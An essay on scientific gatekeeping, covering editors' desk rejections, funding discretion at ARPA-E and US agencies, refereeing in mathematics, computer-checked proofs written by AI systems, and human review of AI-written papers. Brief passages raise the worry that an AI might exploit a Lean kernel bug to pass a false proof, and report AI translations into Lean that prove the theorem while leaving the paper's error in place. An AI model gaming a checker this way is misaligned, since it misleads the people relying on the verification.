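*Desk rejection.* At some journals, editors reject a substantial majority of submissions without outside review. *Checkability and the Editorial Gate*, a critique of the practice, accepts that journals need a filter because reviewers' time is scarce. It objects that a single editor decides quickly, often from the title, the abstract and a brief look at the rest, using criteria such as novelty and likely interest that have no objective definition. When several editors of one journal screened the same submissions independently, they agreed only modestly and differed mainly over these subjective criteria. In *Are scientific editors reliable gatekeepers of the publication process*, the editors of *Biological Conservation* examine their own consistency and suggest asking a second editor about papers that are not clear candidates for either review or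 rejection.

Many desk rejections seem to need little specialist knowledge. *Making the first cut* analyses editors' comments on 369 manuscripts that the journal *Academic Medicine* rejected without review in 2014 and 2015. In 92 per cent of cases, the comments mentioned a weak research question or study design, which an experienced researcher from a neighbouring field can often recognise. But the reasons editors wrote down may not be their main ones, since an editor who finds a paper dull can usually find a flaw in its design too.

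*The choice of reviewers.* Collins and colleagues use the term technical formulation for deciding which kinds of expertise a question requires. Their example is the contamination of sheep farms in Cumbria, in north-west England, after Chernobyl. Scientists treated it as a question about radioactive isotopes, soil and vegetation, and so left out the farmers, who knew how sheep farming worked on those pastures. An editor makes the same kind of mistake by sending a paper that predicts heart attacks with a new statistical method to two cardiologists. The editor may then receive two competent reports on the cardiology and not learn that the method is wrong.

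Collins and colleagues would have practitioners of the field make such choices together with social scientists who understand how expertise works. At a journal, one editor usually makes them, which gives that editor a lot of influence over the verdict.

*Conflicting reports.* When one referee favours a paper and another opposes it, the editor usually can't repeat the analysis to see who is right. A fluent editor can judge whether an objection bears on the paper's main claim, ask the authors to respond and tell whether their answer resolves it. An editor who isn't fluent can only count the recommendations, follow the more eminent referee or send the paper to a third.

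### What became of 1,008 manuscripts

Researchers have studied how well editors choose by following rejected papers to the journals that eventually published them. The best-known study, *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping* (Siler, Lee and Bero, 2015), covers 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals, *Annals of Internal Medicine*, *The BMJ* and *The Lancet* (named in Physics Today's *Journal rejection doesn’t imply lack of article importance*, 2014). Editors desk-rejected 722, and the journals accepted 62.

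On average, the editors sorted manuscripts well. Among the rejected manuscripts that other journals later published, those the editors had rejected without review received fewer citations than those they had sent to reviewers. This comparison is more informative than one between accepted and rejected papers, because a paper in *The Lancet* attracts citations partly because of where it appears, whereas both groups here were published elsewhere. Reviewers' comments may have improved the papers they saw, which would explain some of the difference.

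The three journals had rejected the 14 most cited of the 808 manuscripts that were eventually published, 12 of them without sending them out for review. Siler and colleagues ask whether peer review is poorly suited to recognising the most important ideas.

These figures give little reason to think that the journals were hostile to exceptional papers. The 62 accepted manuscripts were only about 8 per cent of those that reached print, so an editor picking 62 at random would have had roughly a one-in-three chance of missing all 14. Editors also desk-rejected 72 per cent of all manuscripts, so about ten of any 14 would have been expected to end that way. The figures do suggest that editors who could tell weaker papers from stronger ones showed no ability to pick out the few that other researchers would cite most.

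Some of the 14 may also have been good papers that did not suit the journal. Theodora Bloom, an editor at *The BMJ*, replied to the study on the journal's blog in *Peer review and gatekeeping* (2014). She argues that critics who blame peer review for every rejection confuse the technical assessment of a paper with editors' gatekeeping. A laboratory method can be cited thousands of times and still be of no use to the family doctors who read a general medical journal. This argument defends an editor who recognised a paper's importance and passed it on, but not one who failed to notice its importance.

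A direct test suggests that editors often fail to recognise papers that will be highly cited. In a study presented at the Peer Review Congress, a conference for research on journals, ten editors of *The BMJ* sorted manuscripts into categories by how often they expected each to be cited. Nine of the ten put more than half of the manuscripts in the wrong category. Their agreement with the actual categories, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.02 to 0.27, where 0 is chance. Papers that an editor placed in a higher category tended to gather more citations, but with wide variation, and editors frequently gave low ratings to papers that were later highly cited. Siler and colleagues found the same pattern, but without a record of the editors' predictions.

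Evidence from other journals also supports the claim that rejection sorts papers broadly. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* (2018) compares rejected papers with others in the journal that eventually published them, which removes much of the advantage of appearing in a famous journal. Rejected papers did worse than the new journal's median paper for 93 per cent of the rejecting journals, and on average they received only 40 per cent as many citations. Both editors and reviewers contributed to these decisions, so the results don't measure editors' judgement alone.

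### The missing comparison

None of this shows whether editors would choose better if they still practised. Siler and colleagues pooled the three journals' decisions and did not compare editors who saw patients or ran studies with those who had stopped. The editors may have misjudged papers because they were out of practice, or because citations are hard to foresee. Most specialists at the Novo Nordisk Foundation also failed to foresee them when they gave a proposal a top score.

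The *Journal of Artificial Societies and Social Simulation* (*JASSS*) offers a partial comparison, because its editors specialise in the field it covers, computer models of social behaviour. *Assessing peer review by gauging the fate of rejected manuscripts* traces 456 manuscripts that *JASSS* rejected. Those that later appeared in other journals averaged 13.7 citations, compared with 34.4 for the articles *JASSS* published. But specialists missed good papers too. More than half of the rejected manuscripts that found another journal went to one with a higher impact factor (a measure of how often researchers cite a journal's recent articles). Of these, 38 per cent were cited more than the average *JASSS* article of the same year.

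These findings don't show whether specialist editors are better or worse than the medical ones, because the journals differ in subject, size and how many papers they can accept. A fair test would require giving the same submissions to full-time editors and to working specialists, having each group screen them alone, and following the papers afterwards, which none of these studies did.

### Papers that cross disciplines

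An editor's choice of reviewers ought to matter most for a paper that belongs to several fields, and many researchers believe that journals penalise such papers. Xiang, Romero and Teplitskiy (2025), in *Evaluating interdisciplinary research*, tested this on 128,950 manuscripts submitted to 62 journals of the Institute of Physics's publishing company between 2018 and 2022, including rejected ones. They separated two ways in which a paper can be interdisciplinary: its topic, which they judged from the title and abstract, and its knowledge base, which they judged from its references. For each they calculated

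I = 1 − Σ sᵢⱼ pᵢ pⱼ,

where pᵢ is the share of the material in discipline i, sᵢⱼ is how similar disciplines i and j are, and the sum runs over every pair, including each discipline paired with itself. A paper entirely about physics scores 0. One split equally between physics and biology, if their similarity is 0.2, scores 1 − (0.25 + 0.25 + 2 × 0.25 × 0.2) = 0.4. If the second discipline were materials science, with a similarity of 0.8, the score would be only 0.1.

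The two kinds had opposite effects, both small. The table shows the change that went with a difference of one standard deviation.

| | Favourable review | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| More interdisciplinary topic | −0.4 percentage points | −1.2 percentage points |
| More interdisciplinary references | +0.7 percentage points | +0.9 percentage points |

A broad topic did not hurt a paper that also cited broadly. Xiang and colleagues suggest that editors may send such papers to reviewers from several disciplines, who each expect their own field's work to be cited. If so, some reviewers are using the reference list as a proxy for quality, though a paper that covers two fields and cites only one may well have missed something.

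A broad topic reduced a paper's chance of acceptance more than its chance of a favourable review. About 80 per cent of reviews were favourable. If acceptance required two favourable reviews, a 0.4-point drop in the chance of each would lower acceptance by about 0.6 points, half the actual drop. Editors may have added the rest, either by rejecting papers without review or in weighing mixed reports. In single-discipline journals, papers with wide-ranging references received more favourable reviews but were less likely to be accepted, which also suggests that editors contributed. They may just have decided, as Bloom would say, that a paper did not fit the journal. Papers with broad topics or wide-ranging references faced no penalty in journals that the publisher lists as interdisciplinary or under several subjects.

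Of the publisher's 224,259 submissions, Xiang and colleagues could measure only those with a public record, so these estimates leave out most rejected papers that never appeared anywhere. The true penalty for a broad topic could therefore be larger.

### Programme directors who can overrule reviewers

Most funders require staff to follow reviewers' scores fairly closely. The Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy (ARPA-E), which the US government set up to back risky energy technology, does not. Each programme director designs a programme around a technical target, collects outside reviews of the proposals and then recommends which to fund, and the agency's head nearly always agrees.

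Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, examined 1,216 proposals from 2009 to 2015. On average, three outside reviewers scored each one from 1 to 5. To measure how often directors departed from these scores, they compared each programme's choices with a ranking by average score. In a battery programme that funded nine of 74 proposals, for example, a funded proposal counted as "promoted" if its average score was below the ninth highest. Of the 165 funded projects that had finished by the end of 2015, 55 per cent were promoted. If directors had ignored the reviewers' scores, the figure would have been closer to 69 per cent.

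Among proposals with the same average score, directors preferred those on which reviewers disagreed, especially those that at least one reviewer had rated highly. A low rating from one reviewer made little difference once directors had allowed for a high rating from another. Langfeldt saw the reverse in Norway, where elimination by majority vote favoured proposals that nobody opposed. In interviews, several directors said that they ignored the scores and read the comments. Staff also described discounting reviewers who were far from their own area or who marked everyone harshly, as a fluent editor would when faced with conflicting reports.

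The promoted projects did about as well as the others in the short term. The table gives the difference, adjusted for the programme, the size of the award and the type of organisation, with 95 per cent confidence intervals calculated from the reported standard errors.

| Sign of progress | Share of all projects | Difference for promoted projects (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| At least one publication | 45% | −5.5 (−20 to +9) |
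| At least one patent application | 42% | +2.6 (−20 to +25) |
| Market activity, such as private investment | 32% | +3.1 (−14 to +20) |
| Any of these | 75% | +4.2 (−10 to +18) |

The ranges are wide enough to include a sizeable gain or loss. One warning sign was that projects ranked low on their worst single review were 14 points less likely to lead to a patent application, though with 15 comparisons one such result could easily arise by chance. The agency wants a few technologies that transform the energy system decades later, which none of these measures captures.

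A bigger difficulty is that nobody knows how the high-scoring proposals that directors passed over would have performed. One would expect equal results if directors saw real strengths that reviewers had missed, but also if the scores did not predict performance, in which case choosing low-scoring proposals does no harm and takes no skill. To tell which explanation is right, the agency would have to fund some of the proposals its directors wanted to reject. Kearney also invests with a firm that backs companies ARPA-E has funded, so there is reason for some caution about a favourable reading.

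ARPA-E hires these directors for three-year terms as technical experts, often with careers like those of the reviewers. They have therefore practised recently and have no long career at the agency to protect by choosing safely. Their record gives some support to letting one knowledgeable person overrule the reviewers' average, but much less support to letting an officer who left research twenty years ago do so.

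### Changes at the US agencies

In 2025 and 2026, the US government moved to reduce the influence of reviewers' scores on awards at its two main funders of academic science. An August 2025 executive order directed agencies to have senior appointees review awards and to treat peer reviewers' recommendations as advisory. That November, NIH told its institutes to stop relying on paylines, the percentile cut-offs that had determined most funding decisions in advance. Staff now have more discretion to fund an application over one that scored better.

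In May 2026 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president, proposed new rules for grants. Kovac (2026), in *Scientists overwhelmingly against rule change*, reports that the rules would give political appointees a say over awards and that hundreds of thousands of scientists had objected. ARPA-E's results don't support such a rule, because its directors understood the technology, while an appointee would not need practice in a field or fluency in it. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) planned to align its process with the proposal but had dropped the plan for the time being by mid-November, according to van Deelen (2026), in *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now*.

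NSF is still changing how it chooses what to fund. In *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science*, a letter from the official acting as director, Stone (2026) promises to combine merit review with a more deliberate "portfolio-based" approach and to consolidate funding programmes. ARPA-E's directors also considered projects as a portfolio, and would fund several approaches to a better battery even if the reviewers' favourites all used the same one. Outside reviewers who see only a few proposals cannot choose projects this way, so an agency that wants a balanced portfolio has to leave more of the decision to its staff.

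In August 2026, NIH asked for comments on a proposal to tell applicants less about how study sections judged their applications. *NIH Plan To Keep Peer-Review Scores For Grants Secret Draws Concern* (SEJ, 2026), a news digest from the Society of Environmental Journalists, notes worries about transparency and political interference. The Open Research Funders Group also objected and offered alternatives (ORFG, 2026). Without a score, a rejected applicant would find it much harder to tell whether the study section's scientists had disliked the application or the agency had overruled them.

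## Mathematics: referees and computer-checked proofs

Referees in mathematics rely on deference and proxy signals, although they should be better able than referees in any other field to do without them. A proof is supposed to set out every step from accepted facts to the theorem, so a qualified reader with enough time can check it without taking anything on the author's word. A referee of an experimental paper has to take the data on trust, because repeating the experiment would take a laboratory and several months. For the longest proofs, mathematical referees for a long time had little choice but to use deference and proxy signals too.

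### How closely referees read

For *Peer Review and Knowledge by Testimony in Mathematics* (2010), Christian Geist, Benedikt Löwe and Bart Van Kerkhove surveyed journal editors about what they expected of referees. Not all the editors expected a referee to check every proof in detail. This matters because mathematicians constantly build on published theorems they have never checked, assuming somebody else has.

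For *On the Nature and Role of Peer Review in Mathematics* (2017), Line Edslev Andersen interviewed mathematicians about refereeing. Her interviews suggest that referees seldom check a paper line by line. They ask whether the method could plausibly give the result, read closely where they suspect trouble, and check less carefully when the author has a good record.

A referee can reject a proof without finding the faulty line by showing that the same method would prove something false. Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. If a proposed proof would also work for n = 2, it must be wrong, because 3² + 4² = 5². Specialists know many such tests, often from their own failed attempts, though an outsider fluent in the field's language could learn some of them in conversation.

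An author's record is indirect evidence that a proof is correct, and it can mislead even the author. In 1991, Vladimir Voevodsky, who later won the Fields Medal, published a theorem with Mikhail Kapranov. Carlos Simpson posted a counterexample in 1998 but could not say which step of their proof was wrong, and Voevodsky went on believing the theorem until 2013. He concluded that mathematicians hardly ever check a technical argument in detail if they trust its author and it resembles arguments they know to be correct.

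Referees read every line of a proof when the result is important enough. Nicholas Katz spent the summer of 1993 on one part of Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, emailing Wiles whenever he could not follow a step. One of his questions exposed a gap, and Wiles needed another year and Richard Taylor's help to get around it. This kind of checking requires a referee who could do comparable work and an author who can answer the referee's questions.

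Mathematicians can also disagree about a proof that all of them can follow. In *On Mathematicians' Different Standards When Evaluating Elementary Proofs* (2013), Matthew Inglis and colleagues showed 109 research mathematicians a purported proof from undergraduate calculus. The mathematicians disagreed substantially about whether it was valid, and those who accepted it usually didn't change their minds after reading an objection. Part of the disagreement is presumably about how much an author may leave out.

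### The Kepler conjecture

In 1611, Johannes Kepler proposed that no arrangement of equal balls fills a larger share of space than the pyramid in which greengrocers stack oranges, which fills about 74 per cent. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, which he had completed with his student Samuel Ferguson. It included some 250 pages of text and about three gigabytes of computer programs and data, because the argument relied on a computer to work through thousands of cases.

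The *Annals of Mathematics* gave Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture to a panel of twelve referees led by Gábor Fejes Tóth. After about four years, the panel reported that it was 99 per cent certain of the proof but could not certify the computer calculations. The editor, Robert MacPherson, told Hales that the referees had "run out of energy". The journal published the proof anyway in 2005.

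These referees were specialists with far more time than most reviewers get. They based their estimate of 99 per cent on the parts they had checked and on the soundness of the strategy, but they had to rely on Hales for the calculations.

Hales responded by organising a formal proof, in which a computer checks every step. He expected it to take twenty years, but the team finished in 2014, after eleven years, and 22 authors published the result in 2017. They had to correct errors in the original text, but none of these invalidated the proof.

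The theorem that the computer checked is short. For every packing of balls of radius 1, there is a constant c such that, for every r of at least 1, the number N of ball centres within distance r of a fixed point satisfies

N ≤ πr³/√18 + cr².

Each ball has volume 4π/3 and the region has volume 4πr³/3, so the balls fill roughly N/r³ of it. Dividing the inequality by r³ gives an upper bound of π/√18 + c/r on this fraction. As the region grows, c/r approaches zero, leaving π/√18, or about 0.7405, which is the density of the oranges. A patient reader with school mathematics can therefore confirm that the formal theorem is Kepler's conjecture, even though twelve specialists could not finish checking the proof.

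Ordinary refereeing becomes less reliable as proofs get longer. The classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of symmetry, originally took about 100 mathematicians roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles, according to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026). If referees let through only one serious mistake per 10,000 pages, a proof that long would have a 78 per cent chance of containing at least one (1 − e⁻¹·⁵).

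In October 2026, the company Axiom released a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which dozens of AI agents had written in 24 days under human direction. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that they found an issue in a published argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem, one of the classification's main components. They used a different argument to avoid it, so specialists had been right to believe the classification despite the issue.

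### What a computer checks

Lean, which dates from 2013, is the most popular language for formal proofs among mathematicians. An author writes definitions, the statement of a theorem and a proof in Lean. Software breaks the proof into elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step obeys the rules of logic. Authors can build on Mathlib, a large shared library of definitions and theorems that human experts have checked.

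Until recently, a formal proof could take years of work. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) explains how any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can verify their own papers. If authors routinely did this, referees would no longer have to search for faulty steps, and journals would depend much less on the author's reputation.

Referees would still need to know what the computer had checked. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). A few symbols of Lean code appear to state Fermat's Last Theorem, but they let a, b and c be any natural numbers, which in Lean include zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as well-formed, and only an attempt to prove it would fail.

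Buzzard proposes four questions to ask about a formal proof, especially one written by AI. Does the formal statement match the theorem in the paper? Does the code compile, meaning that Lean processes all of it without errors? Does it prove that exact statement, rather than one that only looks like it? Does the proof avoid relying on a bug in Lean's kernel?

Even compiling a formal proof can be hard. When Anthropic asked him to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He declined to vouch for anything until the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores.

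### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. Its models worked for an average of three hours on each result. A referee who gave each manuscript one working week would need about fourteen years to check them all.

In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) describe the release as industrial pollution. In 1979, they and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading, criticising and using it. That process depends on scarce human attention, and they think posting hundreds of dense manuscripts uses up that attention without contributing to the process.

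OpenAI soon withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error. About 45 per cent of the 722 came with Lean code, but these three did not. Three withdrawals among the 400 or so manuscripts without code are weak evidence of how many others are wrong, since nobody had refereed the whole collection.

The presence of code can mislead too. Buzzard counted 290 theorems that came with code, but for about 38 of them the code did not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had never claimed otherwise. One of these manuscripts proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. A referee who accepts a manuscript because it comes with Lean code is relying on a proxy signal, as a fellowship panellist does when judging an applicant by the name of their university.

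Each manuscript also lists its author only as "OpenAI", as the mathematician Benjamin Friedman notes in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). A referee therefore can't rely on the author's record in the relevant branch of mathematics, as mathematicians usually do, and has no named mathematician to email as Katz emailed Wiles.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which govern how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper for a referee to read. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports Alpöge's explanation that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The argument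 draws on most of the number theory of the last fifty years, according to the number theorist Filippo Nuccio (cited in Torres), so hardly anyone could have worked in all the areas it uses.

The next day, the Lean community certified the proof as correct. The table follows *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) and adds who could have done each check.

| Question | How the community answered it | Who could do this |
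|---|---|---|
| Is the statement right? | Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the one in Mathlib | People who know the subject and can read Lean |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it without errors | Anyone with a large enough computer |
| Does it prove that statement? | Two programs compared the theorem with a separate file that uses only Mathlib | Anyone who can run the programs |
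| Is the proof valid? | Several independently written checkers accepted it | Anyone who can run them, though writing one takes expertise in logic |

Only the first answer required anybody to know what the Riemann hypothesis is, and mathematicians had supplied it well before the proof existed. In *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe building the theory of the zeta function in Mathlib, including a formal statement of the hypothesis. In that statement, if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor one of the "trivial" zeros −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. The statement excludes 1 because Lean requires every function to have a value at every point, so Mathlib assigns the zeta function a value there. The exclusion looks odd to a number theorist, because the function is infinite at 1.

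The statement was already public, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have adjusted it to suit the proof. A manuscript that introduces its own definitions lacks this protection.

Other mathematicians repeated the checks and extended them. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) covers all five main theorems, including the generalised hypothesis for a related family called Dirichlet L-functions. All 175,187 files compiled, and the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026), one independent checker went through the entire proof in under 28 minutes.

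De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, explains that Lean's developers published two reports in August on bugs in the kernel, which checks proofs, and that AI agents had proved very effective at finding such bugs. A kernel bug could let a false proof through. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls a worry that an AI system might exploit a bug instead of finding a proof, though he had never seen one try this unless asked.

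Breitner therefore supervised Claude in writing a new checker, con-leche, and a formal proof that the checker cannot accept a false theorem if its underlying set theory is consistent. Lean's official kernel checked that proof. This sounds circular, and DeMillo and Lipton count regress among their objections to automated proof, but a false proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have to get past several programs written by different people in different languages. Anyone uneasy about an AI-written checker approving an AI-written proof can use the older checkers, which gave the same result.

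Friedman believes theorems that Lean has verified, but calls this basically an appeal to authority because he has not convinced himself by studying the proofs. He is right that most mathematicians will accept the Riemann hypothesis on the word of people like Rubinstein and Sutherland. But this deference is safer than the kind the fellowship panels practised, because a doubter can download Rubinstein's scripts and run them without knowing any number theory. The historian who deferred to the specialist on Russia had no way to check whether the proposal was banal.

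On the day of Alpöge's announcement, another mathematician posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written by a human, Alessandro Masullo. Torres reports that readers using AI models found problems in it within hours. When readers object to a written proof, specialists still have to decide whether each problem is fatal, repairable or a misunderstanding, which nobody needed to do for the Lean proof.

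### The Yang–Mills committee

OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists took longer to check, for reasons that had little to do with logic. The theory describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, and physicists have used it for decades without a proof that it makes mathematical sense in four dimensions. OpenAI brought its proof to five eminent theorists who had not expected it or asked for it. Their chair, David Gross, shared a Nobel prize for work on the strong force. Another member, Arthur Jaffe, co-wrote the official description of the million-dollar prize problem, half of which this proof settles.

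In early November, the committee was checking whether the definitions and the statement of the problem matched standard usage in physics and mathematics. By the 25th, it had accepted the proof. In a statement that day, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explain that a computer determines whether such a proof is valid, and that the hard question is whether it proves the theorem announced. The formal theorem OpenAI first offered was a bit too weak to show that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee devised stronger tests, and the submission passed them.

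As a simplified example of a valid proof that falls short in this way, suppose the formal theorem said only that some quantum field theory satisfies the usual mathematical axioms. Physicists have long known that theories of particles that never interact satisfy these axioms, so the theorem would be true and provable but would establish far less than anyone wanted. The computer would accept the proof, and a reader who didn't know the field might accept it too.

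The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work that the construction builds on. The kernel cannot detect this, because a proof's validity does not depend on who had the idea.

Many mathematicians objected that the committee kept the proof to itself during the review. Lausson (2026) reports in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* that the committee was under pressure to publish and planned to release the Lean code first and hold back 1,147 written pages. The code came out the following week with a part still missing, according to Lausson (2026) in *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI*.

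Douglas and colleagues argue that a short delay was justified because it let them publish the proof with an account of what it does and does not establish. They concede that a group should not set such a policy for itself, and on 25 November they released everything else they had, marked as unassessed. The Riemann proof is a good argument for releasing early, since dozens of strangers checked it in a day, but they had a trusted statement to compare it with. For Yang–Mills, specialists had to work out what the right theorem was, and a larger crowd with more computers would not have helped much with that.

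### The paper beside the code

A journal's readers learn from the written proof, and a valid Lean proof does not guarantee that the written one is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) explain in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that an AI system translating a paper into Lean is usually judged successful if Lean accepts a proof of the theorem. The system can therefore succeed by replacing a wrong step with one that works, which proves the theorem but leaves the mistake in the paper. Their main example is OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can blow up. They report that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one.

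They also prove that no computer program can resolve the ambiguities of mathematical prose in every text, as a faithful translation requires. The result doesn't show how often translations of ordinary papers go wrong, but it supports their practical warning that somebody has to compare the translation with the original. The Yang–Mills committee included that comparison in its review.

### Which tasks need a practitioner

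A referee who cannot follow a proof can still be useful once a computer has checked its steps. Comparing the formal statement with the theorem often takes fluency in the formal language more than experience in the field. Buzzard thinks that any mathematician competent in Lean would spot the zero in the faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem, even without knowing how to prove the correct one. The referee does need to be able to read Lean, which many specialists cannot do.

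The Yang–Mills case required more than fluency in the field's language. An outsider as immersed as Collins was among gravitational-wave physicists might have asked whether the theorem singled out Yang–Mills theory. But devising a precise test that would settle that question is a contribution to the field, and the people who devised it had contributed to the field before.

Fluency in a field helps a lot in judging importance, as it did with Weber's 1996 paper, which specialists knew to ignore. The importance of a famous conjecture is easy to judge, because generations of mathematicians have already said they want the answer. Most of the 372 problems in OpenAI's release are less famous, and a problem can stay open for decades because nobody cared much about it. Someone who talks regularly to the specialists would know which problems they care about.

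Credit is harder to judge. Someone fluent in a field knows who worked on a problem and can notice a missing name. A referee usually has to understand a construction to see that it depends on another person's idea, and with a long Lean proof that may mean working out the idea from the code. Rubinstein's guide to the Riemann proof includes a census of the published results the proof uses, which will help number theorists work out whom to credit for what.

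Practitioners are needed most for understanding the proof well enough to teach it. Within two days of the announcement, Rubinstein had written a 265-page draft with the help of three AI systems. It deduces the Riemann hypothesis from one central inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen further claims, none of which it proves outright. Naskręcki's *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into fourteen components and identifies the estimate where the main difficulty lies. Alpöge, who had guided Claude to the approach, said he too still intended to do his best to understand the argument.

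Two days before the Riemann proof appeared, DeMillo and Lipton predicted that separating solving from understanding would produce a sterile store of "dead logical artifacts". That already looks too pessimistic. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original length, and Rubinstein confirmed that it proves the same five theorems. Number theorists clearly want to learn from this proof. DeMillo and Lipton's worry about attention applies better to the hundreds of manuscripts with no famous name attached.

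Work on definitions may be the easiest of these tasks to neglect. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) welcome large-scale formalisation but warn that a hurried effort would probably do lasting damage. The classification of finite simple groups illustrates one danger. Its formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, which are in an AI-generated library, not in Mathlib. They include definitions of the sporadic groups, 26 exceptional cases that fit no general pattern.

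Buzzard considers the proof the best evidence that the definitions are right. If one of the sporadic groups had a faulty definition, the list would probably be wrong and nobody could have proved it complete. This reasoning covers mistakes that make a theorem false, as the zero did with Fermat, but not mistakes that make a theorem too weak, like the one the Yang–Mills committee caught. A specialist in finite groups who reads Lean could look for mistakes of the second kind directly, and 5,600 lines is a small job compared with 15,000 pages. As of mid-November, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have done this for the sporadic groups.

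## AI-written papers and proposals before human reviewers

Outside mathematics, no program can certify that a paper's conclusions follow from its evidence, so people have to judge AI-generated research by reading it. Most trials so far have been in machine learning, where an AI system can run its own experiments without a laboratory.

### Three papers at a workshop

In 2025, researchers from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and several universities submitted three papers written by their system, the AI Scientist, to a workshop at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference. Workshops are smaller meetings alongside the main conference, with a lower bar for acceptance. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system generates ideas, drops any that look too close to published work, writes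 and runs the code, and drafts the paper. The researchers gave the system only the workshop's theme, which was the limitations of deep learning, including ideas that had failed to improve deep learning.

The organisers had agreed to the experiment. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from an AI system but not which ones, and they could opt out, according to *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025), an earlier report on the system. One of the three AI-written papers scored 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, above the workshop's average acceptance threshold and in the top 45 per cent of submissions, while the other two fell below the threshold. The organisers said they would very probably have accepted the higher-scoring paper if the team had not withdrawn it, as agreed beforehand.

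The workshop accepted 70 per cent of submissions, compared with 32 per cent at the main conference. If three ordinary papers each had a 70 per cent chance, at least one would be accepted 97 per cent of the time (1 − 0.3³), and on average about two would be. One acceptance out of three is slightly worse than the average for human authors, though three ordinary papers would also get one or none about 22 per cent of the time. The trial shows that an AI system can write a paper that reviewers find acceptable, but gives little evidence of how often it can do so.

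The researchers also picked the most promising outputs at each stage, checking that the idea suited the theme, that the code ran and did what the idea required, and that the formatting was right. Lu and colleagues point out that the same papers would have existed without this filtering. But the workshop's reviewers would have had to find them among the outputs the researchers discarded, so practitioners had in effect already done a first round of review.

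The team itself judged that one paper met the workshop's standard and none met the main conference's. It chose the same paper as the reviewers, which is mildly reassuring about their judgment, but a random pick from the three papers would match theirs a third of the time, and the team may already have known the scores. The team also listed the system's common faults, including underdeveloped ideas, code that implements the main idea wrongly, and inaccurate citations.

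Other companies have reported more success. R&D World reports Autoscience's claim that ICLR workshops accepted three of four papers by its system, Carl. The company also says that one full-length paper needed only minor human edits to citations and formatting. A paper by Intology's Zochi appeared in the main proceedings of ACL 2025, a leading conference on language processing, though people helped prepare the manuscript and answer the referees. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) warns that a developer can submit many papers and report only the acceptances. If each weak paper has a one-in-ten chance of acceptance, a developer who submits twenty has an 88 per cent chance of getting at least one accepted.

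### Two questions and the people who asked them

Kirgis and colleagues instead chose judges who had spent months on the same question as the AI. They found two research teams that had submitted papers to the NeurIPS conference but not yet made them public, so an AI agent could not look up their answers. The agent received each team's research question, six days, $3,000 of model usage, processors for its experiments and full access to the web. Members of the original teams then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

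One question was how to describe and control the personas that a language model adopts. The other was how to detect, for a type of model that makes predictions from tables, when new data no longer resemble the data the model has been working with. The agents handled all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but both reviewers rejected the papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6 and confidence ratings of 4 and 5 out of 5.

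David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute called the first paper's choices of experiment and method "bizarre" and thought the agent had made them after seeing the results. In the second paper, the agent tried six statistics drawn from the model's internal workings, found that none helped, and concluded that no such signal would help. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto called this conclusion "a huge leap".

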